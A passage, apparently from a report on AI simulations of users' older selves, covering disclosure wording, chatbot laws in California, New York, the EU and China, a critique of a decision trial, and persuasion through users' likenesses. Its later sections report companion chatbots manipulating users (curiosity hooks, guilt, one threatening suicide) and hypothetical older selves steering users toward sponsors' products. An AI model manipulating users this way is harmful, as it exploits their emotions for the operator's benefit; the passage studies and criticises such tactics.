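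The Hong Kong study of aged photos showed that some people feel worse about their future selves after seeing one. Image editors typically add wrinkles and white hair, which are also the features people use to stereotype the old. The character's life story can reinforce stereotypes too. The biology teacher has already retired at 60 and mostly looks back, although many people of that age are working, starting relationships or learning something new. If every older self only reminisces and gives life lessons, a young user learns to expect that interesting things stop happening with age. Designers can give the character current plans and things it hasn't worked out yet.

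Lifelike doubles can also be unsettling, especially when they have the user's own face. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that this discomfort may have reduced the emotional benefits of their more lifelike versions, but they didn't measure it.

Users who find the double's face disturbing should be able to switch it off at any point and continue in text. This is better than making the face more lifelike until the unease disappears, because the unease may protect users a little by reminding them that they are looking at a fabrication. Nobody should take a user's unease as a sign that she fears growing old.

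### One teacher, three futures

The constructed example below gives three possible stories, instead of a single success story, to the 25-year-old who told Future You that she would like to teach high school biology in Boston. No system produced these texts, and nobody has tested them on users.

The figures are real. Half of US high school teachers earned more than about $65,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Teachers earn more in Boston, but living there is also expensive. The National Center for Education Statistics found that about 8% of public school teachers left the profession between the 2020–21 and 2021–22 school years. If 8% left every year, about 43% of a group of new teachers would still be teaching after ten years. This estimate is crude because the 8% includes retirees, and some teachers who leave come back. Still, it shows that leaving within ten years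 is common, and that possibility was missing from the original story.

A future that goes well:

> I'm 60 and I still teach biology in Boston. I nearly quit in my second year because one class wouldn't listen to me. A colleague let me sit at the back of her lessons, and I copied what she did. The typical high school teacher in the US earned about $65,000 when I was your age. Boston paid more, but I still shared an apartment until I was 36. I'm learning to draw plants, though I'm not good at it.

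An ordinary future:

> I taught for nine years, then took a job running school visits at a science museum. About 8% of public school teachers left the profession in one year around the time I started, so I wasn't the only one to leave. I miss some of the students, but not marking on Sundays.

A disappointing future:

> I left after two years. I liked biology, but I dreaded standing in front of 30 teenagers, and I only found that out after I'd paid for the training. For a while I thought of myself as a failure. I work in a hospital lab now, which is a decent job but not the one I wanted.

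Even the good future includes a problem she could prepare for, and the disappointing one is still a life somebody could live with. None of the futures includes a husband, children or a death, because she didn't mention any, and none describes her life before today.

Next to the stories, the software shows where each detail came from:

| Detail | Where it comes from | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
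| Biology, high school, Boston | Her questionnaire | Correct it |
| Pay and the share of teachers who leave | Published figures, with their dates | Open the source |
| The difficult class, the museum, the hospital lab | The language model made them up | Change or delete them |
| Which future is most like hers | Nobody knows | Write a fourth |

The user reads the three stories about her possible futures before any conversation starts. She replaces the museum with a botanical garden because she would rather work outdoors. Then the software asks what in her life now is most likely to get in the way of the first future. She writes that she has never spoken in front of a group. It asks whether she could do anything about that this month, and she emails her old biology teacher to ask if she can help with a class. The mental contrasting has produced a plan that will take her one morning, and she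 will learn more about teaching from the class than from any of the three stories.

If she had written that she couldn't afford the training, asking what she could do this month might sound like blame. The software should then point her to information on grants or to a careers adviser. Some obstacles are too large for a person to overcome, and changing the goal can then be sensible.

One weakness of this method is that users may assume the middle story is the forecast simply because it is in the middle. The software can make this less likely by leaving out the labels "good", "ordinary" and "disappointing" and showing the stories in random order. Statistics can also discourage people. The 8% figure describes all public school teachers and is a poor guide to one person who is unusually good or bad with teenagers, so the software should never convert it into her personal chance of success.

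The disappointing story could upset her, a concern raised in the decision study. The software could describe the story in one line and let her choose whether to open it. If she doesn't, the software would still ask about obstacles, so she can plan for them without meeting an older self who gave up.

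## Telling users what they are talking to and what the law requires

Labels like those on the biology teacher's stories show a user which parts of her future are invented. She also needs to understand that she is talking to a machine, and that whoever runs or pays for it may benefit from what it tells her. The usual notice, "You are talking to an AI", covers only the first of these two points.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is often enough for a customer-service chatbot, because the main risk is that people mistake the bot for a member of staff. But a user who has just uploaded a selfie to have it aged already knows she is talking to software. She may still think it has predicted how her career will go, perhaps by comparing her with thousands of similar people. If she believes AI is good at forecasting, the notice could even make her trust what it says about her future more.

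A commercial interest is harder to notice. Someone using a careers service with ties to certain employers, like the one described earlier, may realise that the character is software and that its career is fictional, but never wonder why that career is at one of those employers.

### Four places to put a notice

Pataranutaporn and colleagues told participants before the chat that they would be talking to a "simulated version" of their future selves. "Simulated" is a weak warning because engineers and forecasters use simulations to get accurate answers, so a user could take the word as a promise of accuracy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their older selves "simulations, not prophecies" and want people to treat them as prompts for reflection, not as authoritative guidance. They also call for explicit disclosure of the simulation's limits. Their phrase would serve users better if it appeared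 on the screen, but "made up" would be plainer.

A notice before the session gets the user's full attention, and she can still leave without uploading anything. Its weakness is that she may have read a dozen confident messages since the notice by the time the older self mentions a parent's death.

The character can also give the warning itself. In Future You, the scripted request for the first message included an instruction to "casually and briefly" mention that the future might be different. A casual warning is easy to skim, but the larger problem is that the character gives it as part of the story. A 60-year-old who remarks that the user's life may turn out differently is still claiming to have had a life. The developers had also chosen phrases such as "when I was your age" to make the two selves feel continuous, so other parts of the script worked against the warning. And because the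 model wrote a new message for each user, nobody could be sure how clear each warning would be. Fixed text, written by a person and displayed outside the character's speech bubble, avoids these problems.

A third method is to label each of the character's replies as it is given. Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words* describes a service that turns someone's documents, photos and interview answers into a chatbot that family or colleagues can question. The service marks each reply Known if it comes from what the person said, Inferred if it is a guess from their views, or Unknown if the chatbot has no answer. The company also answers "No" on its page to the question "Is this really them?"

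The service represents people as they are or were, so its labels need changing for an older self. Nothing about the user's life at 60 is known. "Inferred" would be misleading for most of what the older self says, because it suggests that the model reasoned from evidence when it invented a villa or a promotion. The sources listed beside the biology teacher's stories would make better labels: "From your answers", "Published figure", "Made up" and "Nobody can know". Each sentence should have its own label, because one reply can mix several kinds of statement. "I grew up in Worcester" may come from the questionnaire, while "I've taught in Boston for 30 years" is fiction.

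A language model that assigns labels will sometimes get them wrong, and a false "From your answers" is worse than no label. Software can reduce this risk by allowing that label only where it finds a matching questionnaire answer and marking everything else "Made up". Constant labels would also make the conversation tiresome. A reasonable compromise is to shade invented text in a pale colour throughout and spell out the label only for high-stakes topics such as money, health and deaths. A voice version needs an on-screen transcript to show the shading.

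The fourth method, periodic reminders, is the one lawmakers have favoured. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growth of feelings and attachment. That makes sense for someone who spends an evening with a companion chatbot. But the law usually requires a reminder every three hours, and the conversations in the published trials were far shorter, so no participant would have seen one.

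### Wording that covers all three facts

Nobody has tested the wording below on users. Each text is fixed, so the model can't soften it.

Before any upload:

> This program simulates you at 60. It will make up that person's memories from your answers. It cannot predict what will happen to you. [Company] pays for this service and [hires for some of the jobs it describes].

Above the first message, outside the character's speech bubble:

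> The life described below is fiction. You can ask which parts came from your answers.

When the user asks for a prediction:

> Nobody can know this. The program can invent an answer as part of the story, or help you plan for more than one outcome.

When she comes back another day:

> This is still a program, and it has learned nothing new about your future since last time.

The last text is for returning users, who may assume that the older self's account of the 2050s becomes more accurate as it collects more details about their present lives.

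The operator should state who pays for the simulation even if nobody has a stake in the user's choice. One line is enough, such as "A university research grant pays for this." If operators leave this out when nobody has a stake, the notices on commercial simulations look like accusations.

### Whether notices change anything

No published experiment has varied the notice on a simulated older self. Everyone who talked to one in the first Future You trial received the same warning, so the trial can't show whether the warning had any effect. In the decision study, avatars made from participants' own photographs influenced their choices even though they could hardly have mistaken the avatars for people, which hints that knowing an avatar is artificial may not prevent its influence.

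Research on written persuasion supports this. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change the size of the shift. Readers had some reason to ignore the label, because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. But a memory is useful as evidence only if the event happened, so a "Made up" label might work better than an "AI" label and is worth testing.

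Attachment may be just as persistent. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review theory and earlier findings on why people treat AI systems as human. They conclude that people who know they are talking to a computer may still respond as if it had a mind. Fluent, responsive language tends to prompt that response by itself, much as a pattern in the clouds can lead people to see a face. The review did not test the effect of notices.

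The adolescent study described earlier is more encouraging, since the chatbot whose script disclosed that AI has no feelings appealed to teenagers less than the warm one. The scripts also differed in other ways, so the disclosure alone may not explain the result, but it suggests that the character's whole manner matters more than one sentence at the top of the screen. If an operator displays a clear notice and then has the character reminisce about the user's wedding, the notice loses most of its effect.

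Reminders could also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study companion chatbots, have argued that most users already know they are talking to a machine, and that reminding them may deepen the distress of people who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else. Reminders could do more harm when the chatbot simulates a user's older self. A frightened user may be holding on to the idea that she will reach 60, and interrupting her with a notice that the character isn't real takes that idea away without replacing it.

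This argument rests on plausible cases, and it doesn't justify hiding the truth from the people most likely to rely on the fiction. It does affect when a reminder should appear and how it should be worded. A reminder is least likely to hurt at the start of a session or between topics, and it can mention what the user still has as well as what the program lacks: "This is a program and it can't know your future. You can save what you wrote and show it to someone you trust." Where a law sets a maximum interval between reminders, the software can show one early, at a natural pause, to avoid interrupting a user who is confiding something.

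### California: two laws and a gap between them

None of the laws below mentions simulated older selves. Whether they apply depends on definitions that legislators wrote for other products, so an operator should have a lawyer confirm any interpretation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". The definition requires adaptive, human-like responses and the capability to meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It applies to what the system can do, however the company advertises it. A simulated older self that remembers its user from one day to the next easily meets this definition. One that ends after ten minutes arguably can't sustain a relationship across interactions, and may fall outside it. The exclusions don't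 help a careers tool much because they cover bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a business's own operations or technical assistance.

SB 243 requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. Hardly anyone would mistake a simulation of their older self for a human, so the main disclosure duty may never apply. Whether or not the notice is required, an operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol on its website. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

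SB 243 does not prohibit manipulating users or making false statements about their lives. A simulated older self could tell an adult user that she was happiest after buying the operator's course without violating the law.

When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to tell the user they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexual content. Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, deletes these three rules. It sets no delayed date for the deletion, which under California's usual timetable means 1 January 2027, but most of the duties that replace them start on 1 July. For those six months, California will have fewer specific protections for children who use companion chatbots than it has now. A careful operator would keep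 the three old protections in place.

Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot and is far stricter with children. An operator must determine users' ages, relying first on age data from the operating system or app store, or else give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
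- claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

Little would seem to remain of a simulated older self without claims to emotion or a unique relationship with the user. "I know how you feel, because I was you" contains both claims. A developer could write a version for 16-year-olds that describes a possible career in the third person, but it would no longer simulate the user's older self.

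The default settings would also restrict a daily app. Push notifications and memory between conversations are off, sessions are limited to one hour, and a child's total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them in writing before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. For now, that exemption covers every known seller of simulated older selves.

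When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California law will require the operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked, if that wouldn't endanger the child, or to connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the law lets them use the crisis line alone, which matters for a teenager whose crisis is about her parents.

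Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, which would not include slowly giving up drawing because a simulated older self only talked about biology.

Adam's Law also exempts colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only in educational settings, and employers that offer one only to their workers. An older-self chatbot run by a university careers service could therefore be exempt, but not if the university opened it to the public. SB 243 has no such exemption, so it would still apply.

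### New York: a narrow law, then a very broad one

New York's first law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces its definition of an AI companion: a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions and preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three parts with "and", so a system that lacks one of them seems to fall outside the law.

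Operators covered by the definition must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires them to state that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. Unlike California's, this duty applies even when the fact is obvious. It doesn't require operators to disclose the sponsor or that the future is invented. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day. According to WSHU (2025), Attorney General Letitia James said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies to account for unsafe products. Article 47 has no special rules for minors and no rules on manipulation.

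The second law, Article 48, does have both, but only to protect children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The definition doesn't require memory or a relationship, so it covers a simulated older self even if the user has only one conversation with it.

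Article 48 lists twelve "unsafe" features, and a typical simulated older self has at least four of them. It suggests that it is a human character with emotions, implies a personal relationship with the user, offers personal opinions, and tends to flatter. If it brings up the low point from the user's questionnaire in a session the next day, it has a fifth, because the law restricts the use of personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. The ban applies to such output "at any point" in the interaction, so an honest notice at the start doesn't excuse what the character says afterwards.

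The operator can still offer all this to adults, but only after checking that they are adults. A user's own statement of her age counts only if she says she is a minor, so the operator can't rely on the usual age question in a screening form or a box marked "I am over 18". The operator must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't need government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous. It must delete the age information immediately afterwards and use it for nothing else. An operator that estimates age from a portrait it already holds would have to keep the age check separate from the picture it ages.

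The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier draft, objected that the bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools that benefit minors. The final exemptions are still narrow. They cover systems that provide only research or technical assistance and can't respond on other topics, and systems that a business uses for internal purposes or employee productivity. An older-self simulation that an employer provides for its own new hires would probably be exempt. A university trial that recruits New Yorkers online probably would not, since taking part in research isn't the same as getting research assistance, and survey panels often rely on self-reported ages.

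The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. Users can't sue under the article. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that there are no regulations or rulings yet, and that whether general-purpose chatbots are covered is unsettled. If they are, the companies behind them will have to consider what happens when a 15-year-old asks to talk with herself at 60.

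The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text, and LaCasse gives the same date in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave the date as 1 June and couldn't reconcile it with the bill's text. Operators should prepare to comply by the January date.

Article 48 does not protect New Yorkers who have passed the age check, but general consumer law still covers adults in both states. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. The outcome could affect anyone who advertises a simulated older self as a view of the user's real future.

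### The European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require a relationship either, so one short chat with a simulated older self is enough for it to apply. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest by the first interaction. The article makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception probably covers many older selves, for the same reason that California's notice rarely applies to them.

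The article's rule on deepfakes may be more useful. It requires disclosure of synthetic images, audio or video that resemble an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. A user watching her own aged face is unlikely to be fooled, but her mother might be if she received a clip of the cloned voice. Any file that leaves the app should therefore carry a visible or audible label.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. The proposal gave generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks to their output but didn't postpone the duty to inform users. A provider whose product dates from before August 2026 should check the adopted amendment for its marking deadline.

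Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulation of adults as well as children, which neither state's chatbot laws do. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company that used invented regrets to push indebted users into expensive loans could well violate Article 5. The secretly sponsored careers service that Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine is a harder case. It deceives users and changes their decisions, but a user who ends up in a decent job would have trouble showing significant harm. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

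The two articles do not require a crisis protocol, a minimum age for chatbots or disclosure that a life story is invented. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university trial may fall outside it until the university opens the system to the public.

China's internet regulator published broader draft measures in December 2025. They covered services offered to the public that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with users. A simulated older self fits that description closely, whether the user meets it once or daily. The draft required a prominent notice that users were dealing with AI, further reminders when they showed signs of dependence, and a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companionship services, and a human operator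 to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

The Chinese draft also prohibited emotional manipulation but, unlike the EU law, did not require significant harm. Like the Western laws, it focused on whether users knew they were talking to a machine and did not specifically require providers to label an invented future as invented. Chinese regulators often revise drafts before adopting them, so providers should check each of these points against the measures in force.

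### A careers tool and a daily app in New York

Suppose two companies in New York build simulations of users' older selves with the same language model and nearly the same prompt. The first offers a careers tool on a public website. A 22-year-old describes two jobs she is considering, talks to one older self for ten minutes, and leaves, after which the site deletes everything. The second sells an app in which her older self remembers each day and asks her every evening how she feels about it.

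Under Article 47, the app's maker must display the notice every day and maintain a crisis protocol, because the app has the memory, the unprompted emotional questions and the continuing personal dialogue. The careers tool keeps nothing between visits and doesn't bring up the user's feelings unless she does, so its maker probably doesn't have to do either.

That line makes sense for emotional dependence, which takes time to develop, but not for invented futures. The careers tool shows only one option, and one short conversation can shift a choice. Its user might also type that she doesn't expect to live to 30, and the company should be ready to respond whatever Article 47 requires.

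The careers company could also bring its product under the legal definition without noticing. Suppose it adds a "continue where you left off" button in March, and in May lets the character open with "You seemed worried last time. How are you feeling?" Each change looks minor, but together they meet the remaining parts of the definition. The product team should therefore check the legal definitions at launch and again whenever it adds memory, notifications or questions the user didn't ask for.

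From January, Article 48 removes most of the difference. Both systems give adaptive responses in natural language and play a human character with feelings, so both companies must verify that New York users are adults or remove the features that make the character an older self. An app user goes through the age check once in a long subscription, but the check may take up a noticeable share of a visit to a free ten-minute tool, and some users will leave. The careers company could avoid most of the problem by replacing the conversation with three written stories that the user edits herself, because a fixed text doesn't give ongoing, adaptive responses.

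Across the other laws, the two products compare as follows.

| Law | Ten-minute careers tool | Daily app |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Doubtful, since it can't sustain a relationship across interactions | Covered; crisis protocol needed, AI notice only if users could be misled |
| California, Adam's Law | Same doubt, because the definition is the same | Covered; age checks, and strict limits if children may use it |
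| EU, Article 50 | Covered, unless the AI is obvious | Covered, unless the AI is obvious |
| EU, Article 5 | Covered if it manipulates users and significant harm is likely | Same test, with more opportunities to fail it |
| China, December 2025 draft | Covered if it interacts emotionally with the public | Covered, with reminders about dependence and long use |

Neither company would have to tell an adult user in New York that her simulated older self's career is made up, or who paid for it. Both companies can tell her these things with the four short texts above, at almost no cost.

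## Preventing steering and emotional manipulation

A conversation with a simulated older self can change what a user wants, even if she knows that the simulation is fiction and knows who paid for it. This is often harmless, since people change their minds after talking to anyone. It becomes steering when she is moved by a story that left out the alternative, or by a plea from her own aged face. The decision study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether this happens, but that evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests.

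### What the decision trial found

The researchers recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each person described a decision they faced in the coming year, gave two options, A and B, and named the one they were leaning towards. Most of the decisions concerned education (71 people), careers (50) or moving (32). One person was choosing between law school and starting a family.

The researchers then split them randomly into five groups. The control group thought the decision over in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready. One group met only an older self who had taken option A, and another met only one who had taken option B. A fourth group met both. The fifth group met both and a third older self, who had taken an option the software had proposed. The conversations took 7 to 10 minutes in total, so people who met three older selves had only a few minutes with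 each. Afterwards everyone named their preferred option again.

| Older selves people met | What the researchers counted | Result | Control group | Reported p | Two-sided p from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Moved to A | 18.4% (7 of 38) | 8.1% (3 of 37) | 0.068 | 0.31 |
| Only B | Moved to B | 15.4% (6 of 39) | 5.3% or 2.7% (2 or 1 of 37) | 0.054 | 0.26 or 0.11 |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% (13 of 38) | 10.8% (4 of 37) | 0.015 | 0.026 |
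| A, B and a third | Chose the third option | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 2.7% (1 of 37) | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The counts follow from the percentages and the group sizes. For the two larger effects, the reported p values match a one-sided test, which only considers differences in the direction the researchers expected. A two-sided test is fairer because meeting two older selves could also have made people surer of their original choice. Both effects still pass the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. However, the researchers report five tests of this kind, and a standard correction for that would require a p value below 0.01, which none of the results meets.

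The evidence that a single older self pulls people towards its own option is weaker still. The researchers say in the abstract that single older selves "significantly increased" such shifts, but in the results they describe the effects as marginal. The reported p values also don't follow from the counts. For option A, seven of 38 people switched, against three of 37 in the control group, which gives a p value of about 0.17 even with a one-sided test. For option B, the paper gives the control group's figure as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. Only 2.7% fits the other results, because four people in the control group switched and three of them moved to A. The researchers may have left some people out of these tests, such as those who already preferred the option on show and so couldn't move towards it, but the difference for option A would still be four people.

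The percentages imply that, of the 38 people who met both older selves, eight moved to A and five moved to B. The numbers were almost the same among people who met only one: seven moved to A after meeting only the older self who chose A, and six moved to B after meeting only the one who chose B. Perhaps talking to any contented older self makes people more likely to switch, whichever option it chose. The tests for the single older selves cover only movement towards the option that self chose, so they can't separate this explanation from steering.

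All of these figures describe what people said, a few minutes later, that they would choose. People who had switched were also less determined to follow through than people who hadn't. The researchers suggest that the new intentions hadn't yet become firm, but some of these people may have gone back to their first choice within days.

Among people who met only the older self from option B, uncertainty about the decision fell from 3.43 to 2.93, and sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of their own actions, rose from 5.53 to 5.74. These changes weren't significantly larger than in the other groups. Still, asking users whether they felt in control may not reveal steering, since these people felt more in control after seeing only one side. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI help with financial decisions, recommends measuring changes in people's decisions directly, since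 unchanged trust in an adviser doesn't show that they decided for themselves.

### Wider choice or a taste for novelty

Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the third option their most striking result. They conclude that simulated older selves can widen people's choices by suggesting lives they hadn't thought of. That is plausible, since a good careers adviser does the same.

The comparison can't show that the older self caused the difference, though. According to Science News, the researchers asked the control group whether they would choose a path they hadn't considered before, without suggesting one. The other group received a specific idea tailored to their answers, and heard it from a happy older version of themselves. The same idea shown as text might have persuaded just as many people, and the researchers could have tested this with one more group.

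Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, raised two other objections in Science News. The new option might appeal to people's deeper desires, but it might also lead them to choose badly, because marketing research shows that companies can attract people to inferior options that are new. He also wished the control group had talked to another person, as people with a hard decision usually do. Novelty wears off, so researchers could test the first objection by asking people again after a month. To test the second, they could give a careers adviser the same questionnaire and the same ten minutes as the older self. The adviser might not do better. Adrian Camilleri, the behavioural scientist who studied advice to richer and poorer people, pointed out that people who consult like-minded friends probably don't see all the possibilities.

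The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose decision chatbot came up earlier, disagrees with the whole approach. She argues that in a truly hard choice the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better overall, although they lead to very different lives. Most researchers instead assume that a choice is hard because people don't know enough about how it will turn out. But a woman choosing between caring for her ageing parents and a demanding career may know all the important facts and still be stuck. In Chang's view, the woman resolves the choice by committing to one path and so deciding what kind of person she is, which more information can't do for her.

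If Chang is right, an older self who reports that caring for her parents was worth it adds little, because an older self who had chosen the career would say the same about it. The character also appears to have made the commitment already, so the user only has to agree with it. Even if neither option is better, nudging the user towards one may harm her, because she may find it harder to stick with a life she never really chose.

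Chang's account doesn't fit every decision in the trial. Six people asked about transport, and someone choosing between two cars mostly needs prices and repair records. Someone considering law school may not know how much debt she would have. A program could therefore begin by asking what the user doesn't know. If she has the main facts and still can't decide, it could ask what each choice would reveal about her, or mention that she can wait, which no older self in the trial had done.

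### Why a user's own likeness might persuade

Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that influence is especially hard to resist when it comes through a user's own face and voice. Earlier research gives this some support, although none of it involved an older self.

Resemblance can influence even important judgements. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) altered pictures of political candidates to subtly resemble the voters viewing them. In three studies of separate elections, with more than 1,000 voters, people based their decisions partly on this similarity, even in high-profile races.

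*Self-Endorsing Versus Other-Endorsing* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2011) found that people liked a brand more, and were more willing to buy it, when they saw themselves, rather than a stranger, endorsing it. Photographs were more persuasive than text. *Doppelgangers* (Bailenson, 2012) describes an experiment that put participants' heads on people in billboards for invented brands. Participants remembered those brands better and preferred them, even though the editing was obvious. Telling users that their older self is artificial may therefore not protect them much.

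Virtual doubles can also affect behaviour. In one experiment that Bailenson reviews, people who watched their own double exercise reported almost an hour more exercise the next day than people who watched someone else's double exercise or their own stand still. But the direction of the effect is hard to predict. After students saw their doubles eat candy and gain weight, the men ate more candy than a comparison group and the women ate less. Bailenson also mentions that LinkedIn was placing applicants' photographs in job advertisements so that people could see themselves working for the company. Showing a user's older self in a sponsor's office would be a more elaborate version of the same technique.

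These experiments mostly compared the user's face with a stranger's, and they measured small choices soon afterwards, such as which soft drink people preferred, rather than big decisions such as accepting a job. In the decision trial, every older self had the user's face and voice, so the results can't show what either contributed. People who found the older self more realistic were not reliably more likely to switch. A trial could test the effect of the face by presenting the same words with the user's aged face, with a stranger's face and as plain text.

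Making the face less realistic may not be enough. *Self-Endorsed Advertisements* (Ahn and Bailenson, 2014) reports that even a very slight connection between a person and a virtual self makes a message more persuasive. It's safer to drop the user's likeness altogether whenever the program discusses anything a sponsor sells.

### Guilt, regret and long goodbyes

Companion apps show how chatbots can put emotional pressure on users when a company profits from longer conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short conversation, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list. Across five popular apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness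 app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some characters implied that they would suffer without her or hinted that she would miss something if she left. Others described physically holding her back.

De Freitas and colleagues tested these tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When the bot answered, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent 3.60. When it pleaded that it existed only for the user, they sent 0.93. The "one more thing" line worked by making people curious, while the more forceful lines also made people angry enough to answer back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In three-quarters of the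 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a further experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so even a short careers chat is long enough for it to work.

Companies also risk little by using the curiosity hook. Another 1,137 people each read and rated one of the farewells. They found every tactic more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but the curiosity hook made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), by Karpas, De Freitas said that people aren't very good at detecting this tactic. The ratings suggest that people can recognise it when asked, but don't hold it against the company. Either way, an operator can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

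No study has tested these tactics with a simulated older self, but the role suits them. "Before you go, there's one thing I wish I'd known at your age" would be a strong hook, because the character supposedly knows how the user's life turns out. Guilt might also work better than it did on people who had chatted with an unfamiliar bot for 15 minutes. An older self could tell a user that it will never exist if she turns down a job.

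Appeals for care are harder to judge. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker say such designs exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, to benefit the product at the user's expense.

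A simulation of an older self is meant to make the user care about the character. "Please look after me" could persuade a user to see a dentist or to buy an expensive insurance policy. Because the words are the same in both cases, a reviewer has to ask who benefits and whether the need is real. Dental care, for example, is a real need whatever career the user chooses.

Regret needs a stricter rule because the older self's regret is invented but sounds like testimony. If a human adviser tells a student how many graduates regret their degree, the student can look up the survey, but a user has no way to check a simulated regret. Such regret can also appear without anyone having planned it, as it did for the Popular Science reporter. Good intentions do not excuse the designer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites an established definition of a "dark pattern"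 as an interface that benefits its designer at the user's expense, regardless of what the designer intended. The character could still regret things unrelated to the decision, such as losing touch with friends. If it regrets something about one of the user's options, the older self from the other option should have a comparable regret.

Software that detects manipulation needs to be adapted for simulated older selves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a tool that detects manipulative messages in AI conversations. It looks for hollow flattery, topics that the chatbot introduces as though they followed from the user's question, and first-person claims of lived memories, such as remembering the smell of bread. A simulated older self makes such memory claims in almost every reply, so the tool would flag nearly everything. If that category were switched off, the tool would miss invented regrets.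 A version for older selves could flag only the memories that favour or disparage one of the user's options.

### When a university pays for the older self

In this hypothetical case, a private university puts a free tool called Meet Yourself at 52 on its admissions page. Leila, a 22-year-old who works for a delivery company, is choosing between a promotion and the university's $60,000 master's degree. She tells the tool she is leaning towards the promotion. As a low point in her life, she describes telling her father she had dropped out of an earlier course.

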